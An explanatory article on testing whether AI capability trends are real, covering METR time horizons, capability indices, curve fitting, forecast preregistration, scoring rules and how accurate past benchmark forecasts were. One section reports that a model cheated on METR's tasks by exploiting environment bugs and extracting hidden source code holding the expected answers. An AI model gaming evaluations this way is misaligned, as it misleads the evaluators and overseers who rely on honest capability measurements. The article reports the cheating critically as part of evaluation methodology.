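# Testing whether AI capability trends are real: forecasts, fresh tasks, independent suites and simulated selection

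## Why can a good fit not show that an AI capability trend is real?

A capability trend is a fitted relationship between a measure of what AI systems can do and either time or the amount of computation used to train them. Several of these trends are remarkably straight. Forecasters extend them to estimate when AI systems will be able to do work that now takes a professional a month, and AI developers have tied some of their safety commitments to measures of AI capability like these.

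An AI capability trend may look straight because AI systems improve at a regular pace, or because the choice of tasks, models and results makes irregular progress look regular. Researchers can learn very little about which explanation is right from how closely the points fit the line, so they need other tests. They can score forecasts made before the results came in, check whether the trend holds on tasks written later, compare test suites that different people built independently, or simulate the selection to see how much smoothness it produces by itself.

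### How AI capability becomes a number

Nearly every measure starts from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of problems from large open-source software projects, each with an automatic check of the solution. To follow progress over time, analysts usually plot the frontier series, which is the best score published up to each date. Because this is a running maximum, it can never fall.

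A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of capability. Early models all score near zero on it, and a few years or even months later the best models all score near the top. Two ways of constructing a measure avoid this problem.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. Most of them work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do autonomously. They timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, chiefly in software and machine learning, that run from one second to 30 hours, and let each AI system attempt each task about eight times. For every system they fitted a logistic curve:

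p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is the time a skilled human needs for it, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the human time for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. With β = 1 the formula reduces to h / (h + t), so a system with a horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. The horizon is not the time the system itself spends working, which is usually much shorter.

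The trend comes from a second fit, which uses the results of the first. Kwa and colleagues regressed log h on the release dates of 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 (2019, h = 2 seconds) to o3 (2025, h = 110 minutes). They found that h had a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method as item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, with human time used as the measure of each question's difficulty. The logistic curve does not explain how a system solves a task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical puzzles, calls the curve a convenient form and finds that a curve that decays exponentially with human time ranks the models in much the same order.

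The other construction is the capability index, one number per model estimated jointly from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built theirs from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without any human times:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point, and σ is the same function as before. With α_b = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same benchmark. The zero and the unit of the scale are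 conventions, and Ho and colleagues set both using an old benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

### Where an artifactual trend comes from

A trend is artifactual if its shape or slope comes from selection, reporting, optimization for the test, or the measurement scale, rather than from the capability it was meant to measure. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

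Selection starts with the choice of tasks, because benchmark builders have little use for tasks that every model passes or that no model will pass for a decade. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own method, acknowledges that it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. If a builder always writes questions just beyond the current best model's ability, scores will climb from near zero on every new set, and some of the trend's regularity will come from how the builder chose the questions.

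The models in a trend are also selected. If a company releases four models in a year and three of them fall short of the best rival, the frontier series includes only the fourth. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns readers not to treat it as a complete record, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without an estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical online post, claims that METR adds models only when it thinks they are likely to push the frontier. METR describes less strict criteria, saying that it gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, but also measures models to answer research questions or out of curiosity.

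Selective reporting filters results after they have been measured. A developer that runs twenty benchmarks and announces the twelve on which scores rose has said nothing false, but a chart built from such announcements will show only gains.

Optimization for the test can also produce a good fit. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and developers train heavily on such environments. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks in that range, with publicly known topics. A company could raise its models' measured horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied to the post that the trend also rests on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other datasets. This evidence supports the long-run slope well, but it gives weaker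 support to the latest points.

The effect of the choice of scale is harder to notice, because nothing has to be left out. METR's original tasks span about 17 doublings of length. If they were spread evenly, each doubling would hold roughly 6% of the tasks. If successive models then solved a further 6% of the suite every seven months, their scores would rise linearly in percentage points while their time horizons grew exponentially in hours. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon is roughly a linear function of their index, with each index unit multiplying the horizon by about 40. Linear progress in the index and exponential progress in time horizons can therefore describe the same models, and a good fit can't show which unit is closer to capability.

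### What R² measures

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the line's squared errors to the sum of the data's squared deviations from their average, so a perfect fit scores 1.

A straight line can closely fit results that rise irregularly. For example, ten results measured at equal intervals might be 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 6, 9, 9 and 10. The results don't change in three of the nine intervals, and two jumps of 3 points account for 6 of the 10 points gained. The best-fitting line rises by 1.2 points per interval. Its squared errors total 4.8 and the squared deviations from the mean total 123.6, so R² is 0.96. If each point gained represents one doubling of the time horizon, progress stops for a third of the period and the horizon twice jumps eightfold, but a straight line on a logarithmic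 chart still fits with an R² of 0.96.

A series that rises a long way has large deviations from its own average, and almost any upward line accounts for most of them. The squares 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 accelerate at every step, yet a straight line fits them with an R² of 0.95. Staircase patterns also occur in practice. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports long standstills between records across many different fields, and explains them by occasional radical resets amid steady refinement.

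Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, quote an R² of 0.98 for the time-horizon trend. Their own reanalysis uses 15 frontier models. Kwa and colleagues reported an R² of at least 0.96 for their 12 models. Both values are high, but the staircase's R² matches the lower one. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. If the models were spread evenly over that range, the fitted line could still typically miss a model's horizon by a factor of 1.4 with an R² of 0.98, or 1.6 with an R² of 0.96.

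R² can also miss errors that the data points share. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, because all the models face the same sample of tasks. An error that moves every point up together does not lower R². A small sample can also make a fit look better than it is. Ho and colleagues got an R² of 0.97 when they tried to predict time horizons from a single mathematics benchmark, against 0.85 for their whole index, but they distrusted the higher figure because it was based on about ten models.

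R² also depends on how researchers group systems. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025) fits exponential trends to quantum computing hardware and finds many R² values above 0.85, but only 0.12 for one lifetime measure in neutral atoms, a category that mixes three atomic species. It adds that a high R² does not guarantee that a trend will continue.

The most serious weakness of a good fit is that incompatible curves can all fit well. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to METR's data and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the sigmoid because they fitted it to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises errors in logarithms, and they acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. A sigmoid reaches half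 its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best time horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the implied ceiling was near four hours. By May 2026 METR had added a model that reached the limit of its tasks, about 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. A ceiling near four hours now looks untenable, but growth could still level off later.

Another online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curve shapes to METR's newer data. The four scored nearly equally on predicting observations left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ. Steady exponential growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, a quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027, and a saturating curve almost never does. A commenter argued that METR's older data, which goes back to 2019, would count against some of the shapes, but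 after a refit with all the data, the scores still differed by only about three points.

METR defends the exponential partly because it is simpler. It has seen no slowdown, and because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, tiny changes in the data would give a fitted S-curve a very different ceiling. This is a fair reason to summarise the data with the simpler curve, but it also means that the data do not establish which curve is correct.

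### Three claims inside "the trend is real"

People who dispute whether a trend is real often dispute different things. The phrase can mean any of these:

- Continuation: the next results on the same measure will fall near the extended line.
- Generality: the slope holds on tasks outside the set that produced it.
- Capability: the slope reflects what the systems can do, and would survive if the selection, reporting, optimization and scale were different.

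A trend may continue for years even if it is an artifact, as long as the habits that produce it continue. It may also reflect genuine skill at self-contained programming but not hold for work that involves other people. Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the trend generalizes. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Systems did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

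Forecasts made in advance are evidence about whether a trend will continue. They are much weaker evidence about capability, since a forecaster can extrapolate steady selection as easily as steady progress. Fresh tasks are evidence about capability, because developers cannot have trained on items that did not exist. They are weaker evidence about generality, because new tasks tend to resemble the old ones. Independent suites are the main evidence about generality, and they are also evidence about capability where their builders chose tasks by different rules. Simulated selection addresses only capability, by testing whether assumed selection rules could have produced the trend line without a regular underlying process.

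### When a result can tell two explanations apart

A test result helps decide between two hypotheses when it is much more likely under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the trend is real, in whichever sense is at issue, by its probability if the trend is an artifact. Multiplying the prior odds that the trend is real rather than an artifact by this ratio gives the updated odds.

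Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a reader thinks a trend is equally likely to come from regular progress or from an irregular process smoothed by selection. If a high R² has a probability of 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.19. Seeing a high R² then raises the reader's belief in regular progress only from 50% to 54%, because a high R² was likely either way. Now suppose the reader thinks the slope is equally likely to reflect capability or mere training for the old tasks. If the slope has an 80% chance of reappearing on fresh tasks in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, the ratio is 4, and seeing it reappear raises the reader's belief that it reflects capability from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't reappear, the ratio is one quarter and that belief falls to 20%.

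The ratio depends on which two explanations it compares. Suppose the people who wrote the old tasks also write the fresh ones, and again aim just beyond the best current model. The result is still evidence against training for the test, but its ratio against task selection is close to 1, so it barely helps to rule out task selection.

When a forecast is tested also matters. Besides the simple sigmoid, Ge and colleagues proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for ability in the underlying language models and one for ability gained from later training in step-by-step reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then diverge. A forecaster who followed either curve could have scored well in the spring of 2026, but the score would have given almost no reason to prefer one curve to the other.

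## How is a forecast of a benchmark result registered and scored?

A forecast can test a capability trend only if nobody can change the prediction, or the rule for judging it, after the result is known. To prevent such changes, forecasters publish a dated record of both, called a preregistration. For AI benchmarks, the rule is harder to write than the prediction because a model's score depends on the version of the test, the software around the model, how much computation the model may use and how the testers handle cheating. If the record doesn't specify all of these, someone can later choose whichever option makes the forecast look more accurate.

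### What the record has to fix

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs a yearly survey in which people predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question on a prediction-market site, repeats the rules of one of the survey's questions. Those rules cover much of what a record needs, and problems with the 2025 survey show why the rest matters:

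- Data cutoff: the last date from which the forecaster may use information. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 2% to 24%, according to the research institute Epoch AI. People who answered before and after the announcement faced different problems, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives separate rankings for the two groups.
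- Eligible models: whether unreleased models count, and whether testers must have measured a model by the deadline or its developer need only have released it by then. The 2026 survey leaves late measurements to the discretion of the person who resolves the question.
- Benchmark version: when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.
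- Test harness: the software that hands the model its tasks, gives it tools and manages its memory. METR also ran its old tasks on new infrastructure, and o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes.
- Attempts and budget: how many tries the model gets and how much computation it may use. The survey does not allow a system to produce many answers and have an automatic grader pick the best, because human engineers have no such grader. It also caps the computing bill at the wages a human would need for the same work.
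- Treatment of cheating: whether a run in which the model broke the rules counts as a failure, a success or no result.
- Resolution date: including whether later corrections count. Epoch AI changed the 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review of the survey.
- Baseline forecasts: simple predictions, such as no change, that anyone can calculate from data before the cutoff and that the forecast has to beat.

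A forecast question about a capability index needs an additional clause because the index's owner can change the scale. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* requires the resolver to use the latest official scores. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may convert them or declare the question ambiguous.

The record should also name the person who resolves the questions, because rules can't anticipate every case. The 2025 question on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, was resolved using a score that covered only five of them. A question about OpenAI's rating of persuasion risk had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. In the AI Digest survey, the resolver is Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. He stayed anonymous on the 2025 leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing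 how to score them.

### Two models with more than one score

METR (2026) reported in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what happens to those runs:

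| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or some 600 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A forecast that the next OpenAI model would pass 24 hours is wrong under the standard rule and right under the other two.

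Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. A forecaster who had registered "METR's standard method" would have known which row applied. But METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement, so the forecaster also has to record whether a published figure counts when the tester doesn't consider it robust.

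The choice of harness made a similar difference to the score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward notes they choose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

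The amount of reasoning allowed also affected scores, but mainly on the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. On the Provider Adapter, scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. A forecast of 65% for the best score would have been about 2 points too high on the Standard harness and 35 points too low on the Provider Adapter.

Forecasters could have allowed for this, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Yet news outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, which came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to show how well a model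 performs with its developer's own tools. A forecast can be about either, provided it specifies which.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks, with a reading of "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call such a result censored because it gives only a lower bound on the value.

On Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders bet on 18 thresholds between 6 and 50 hours. A reading of "at least 16 hours" settles the thresholds up to 14 hours but leaves "more than 24 hours" open. "More than 16 hours" is also open if the wording is read strictly. The resolver can wait for a better task suite, answer No at the deadline because METR never reported such a value, or cancel the question.

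If there are too few tasks to settle a question, resolving it as No penalises people who expected fast progress. Annulling it seems fairer, but this removes questions precisely when models do very well, so the remaining forecasts will make slow-growth predictions look better than they were. For example, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* includes a clause under which the question may become ambiguous and resolve as not applicable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) drew eight forecasters, and every answer was annulled.

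A forecaster can reduce the risk by predicting a quantity that stays within the suite's range for longer. The 80% time horizon, which is the time humans take on tasks that a model completes four times in five, is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* uses the 80% horizon, with a threshold of three hours. One trader still preferred to bet on annulment, because they expected the 50% measurement to break down on the current tasks and doubted that METR would keep measuring the 80% horizon.

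### Turning a forecast into a score

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and let y be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% probability to "the best horizon will exceed 10 hours" scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

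The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives a worse 0.30. If the score were the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30, so forecasters would have an incentive to overstate their confidence.

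The log score is also proper, but it punishes confident errors much more severely:

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The penalty for being wrong rises to 4.61 at 99% and is infinite at 100%. Under the Brier score, those last two errors score 0.98 and 1.

Proper scores weigh errors differently and can rank the same forecasters differently, so the record should name the score in advance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* uses the Brier and log scores to compare statistical models of METR's data, and also draws Murphy diagrams, which compare forecasts under all proper scores at once. For each threshold q between 0 and 1, a forecast gets a penalty of q if it put the event's probability above q and the event did not happen, and 1 − q if it put the probability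 below q and the event happened. A forecaster with lower penalties at every threshold does better under every proper score for yes-or-no events.

Most benchmark forecasts concern a number. A forecaster can express one as a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that the result will be x or less. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares this curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual result, y:

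CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The bracket 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to horizons of 8 and 16 hours, which are one doubling apart, and the result is 16. Between the two values F is 0.5 and the bracket is 0, so the score is 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 doublings. A forecast of exactly 8 hours would have scored 1 doubling, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the result.

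The record also has to state the unit. Measured in hours, the same hedged forecast scores 2, and across a wide range of thresholds the longest horizons dominate the total. Measuring in doublings gives equal weight to equal ratios. To handle a ceiling, the record can specify that the integral stops at 16 hours, so that forecasters neither gain nor lose from values the suite cannot measure. For a log score, the equivalent is to score the probability of "16 hours or more" as a single event.

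Interval coverage is easier to read. It is the share of results that fall inside the forecasters' stated ranges:

coverage = results inside their intervals / number of intervals

If a forecaster is well calibrated, about eight in ten of their 80% intervals should contain the result. This test is weak when there are few forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have six or fewer of ten intervals contain the result about 12% of the time. A forecaster can also reach exactly 80% coverage by making eight intervals absurdly wide and two absurdly narrow, so reports of coverage should include the widths.

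None of these numbers shows by itself whether a forecast was any good, because some questions are easy. Skill compares the forecast with a baseline:

skill = 1 − error / baseline error

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. If a forecast's average error is 0.3 doublings and the baseline's is 0.6, its skill is 0.5. Difficulty also matters when people choose their questions, as they may in the AI Digest survey, because they can improve a raw average by answering only easy ones. ForecastBench, a test of AI systems as forecasters that Epoch AI tracks, therefore adjusts its Brier-based scale for difficulty. An uninformed guess scores 50% on that scale.

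### One extrapolation worked through

METR's January 2026 figures put Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. An exponential trend predicts its horizon as:

predicted horizon = 320 × 2^(73 / doubling time)

METR had published three doubling times, each fitted to a different period. It later gave Opus 4.6 a value of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. The forecast's error, in doublings, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 719 to the prediction in minutes.

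| Forecast | Predicted minutes | Miss in doublings | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 320 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 196.5 days (data since 2019) | 414 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 471 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 566 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

All four predictions are too low, and the fastest trend comes closest. The skill column depends heavily on the baseline. "No change" is an easy baseline to beat because a record can only rise. The skill of the fastest trend drops from 0.71 to 0.57 when the 196.5-day trend is the baseline instead.

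This is an illustration made after the result, not a registered forecast. The starting model, the target model and the formula were all chosen with knowledge of the result, and the target had just set a record by a wide margin.

The measurements of 320 and 719 minutes are also not strictly comparable, because METR corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March 2026, after the first and before the second. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 10%, every miss in the table would grow by 0.15 doublings.

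Measurement error matters more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the starting point alone was uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. According to METR's note, the choice of tasks often adds uncertainty of a factor of two either way. All three trend forecasts missed by less than a factor of two, so this one result cannot rule out any of them. Both models faced largely the same tasks, so they share part of this error, and that part cancels when the two are compared.

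Some of it does not cancel. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 719 to 431 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores, mostly on a few optimisation problems, are legitimate. Even so, the ranking of the trends depends on this handful of tasks. If 431 minutes replaces 719 and the starting value stays the same, the ranking reverses, with the 196.5-day trend missing by 0.06 doublings and the 88.6-day trend overshooting by 0.39.

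Forecasters can allow for this by predicting the published measurement instead of the true horizon, which requires a wider interval. If the forecast and the measurement each have an independent standard error of 0.5 doublings, the combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 doublings.

### Why a year of results is only a few observations

A year of benchmark news contains hundreds of scores but fewer independent tests of a forecast. For example, the 18 thresholds on Manifold all depend on one number, the year's longest horizon. A forecaster who underestimates that number will be wrong on many of them at once.

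Successive models are linked as well. The doubling-time question uses only models that set a record on release and fits a line to those from the preceding 12 months. When Opus 4.6 came out, according to a commenter on Manifold, that window held seven models and gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. When another model sets a record soon afterwards, most of the same seven stay in the window, so the new estimate largely repeats the old one. All of them faced an overlapping set of tasks, and their developers draw on similar chips and often the same training ideas. If seven results have an average correlation of 0.5 with one another, their mean carries as much information as this many independent ones:

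n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75

The 0.5 is an assumption, but a correlation of only 0.2 would still reduce seven results to about three.

Running each model more often does little to help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, a model would pass or fail all of them in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, the figure is 83%. Adding benchmarks helps somewhat more, but Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld were closely related to scores on the survey's other three benchmarks. Five correct forecasts may therefore reflect one correct guess about the general pace of progress.

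Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluating AI forecasters takes large numbers of diverse and difficult questions. Evaluating human forecasters also takes many questions. If each event in a series has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better per question than one who always says 60%. It would take about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. With seven questions, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about 35% of the time.

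## How accurate have people's registered forecasts been?

People who registered forecasts for the end of 2025 came close on most AI benchmarks. Forecasts registered in 2021 and 2022 were far too low, and some forecasts for 2026 already look too low. The size of these errors is weak evidence about a capability trend unless we know how the forecasters arrived at their numbers, because someone can forecast accurately without using the trend, or miss because they ignored it.

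### The 2025 survey

AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). It recruited participants mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

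The table gives the best score at the time of the survey, the median forecast and the result. The last column shows the forecast's skill relative to a prediction of no change.

| Benchmark | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 (0.23 after o3) |
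| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 (0.96 after o3) |

On RE-Bench, the code the model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so scores above 1 are possible.

Every median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change", but the size of the advantage depends on the starting value. For SWE-bench Verified, skill is 0.73 if the baseline is the earlier record, 0.62 if it is the best eligible score reached during December 2024 (62%), and 0.23 if it is o3's 71.7%. AI Digest did not count o3's score, which it described as the best of five attempts.

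The starting value for Cybench was out of date too. AI Digest told respondents the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. With 45% as the baseline, skill drops from 0.57 to 0.46. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting value and outcome were not measured on quite the same benchmark.

Many respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The overall rate is close to the intended 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because the 684 intervals cover only five outcomes and so provide at most five independent tests.

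The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than the table suggests. Its median combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI puts the first group's median around 30 points below the result and the second group's around 10 points above it. These errors offset each other, so the pooled median landed within a point of the result. The two groups' skill scores, measured against the record each group knew, were only about 0.2 and 0.4, respectively.

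### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave 60% to a rise in cybersecurity risk, 65% to a rise in model autonomy risk and 30% to a rise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. All three happened. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The CBRN question also depended on the resolver's judgement. In spring 2025 AI Digest expected to call it ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but it counted the question as a Yes in the final results.

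The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

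By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but the result was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. They forecast benchmarks well but did poorly on money and public opinion, which also depend on prices, sales and the news.

### Earlier forecasts were far too low

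In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted benchmark records for June 2022 and the three following years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected the record on MATH, a set of competition problems created by his group, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results lay in the far tail of the forecast distributions. Progress on recognising deliberately distorted images was slower than expected, with a result of 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

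The MATH result came out on the day the question closed, when a single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a record moves in such large jumps, the accuracy of a yearly forecast can depend heavily on the closing date.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. The limit explains much less of the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast 2026 performance on MATH with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

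Steinhardt registered his own second-year forecasts, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both well within his expectations. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

A larger tournament in 2022 shows the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI outcomes: results on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and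 8.6%.

Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute cautions that many of these questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple rules. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AI benchmarks in particular.

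### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for that year was too low.

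How much ability improved is less certain. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. Chance has a large effect on scores in such a small set. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If four such models took the test independently, at least one would do so about 18% of the time. The answer to a forecasting question about the best score on any set therefore depends on luck as well as on how good the models are.

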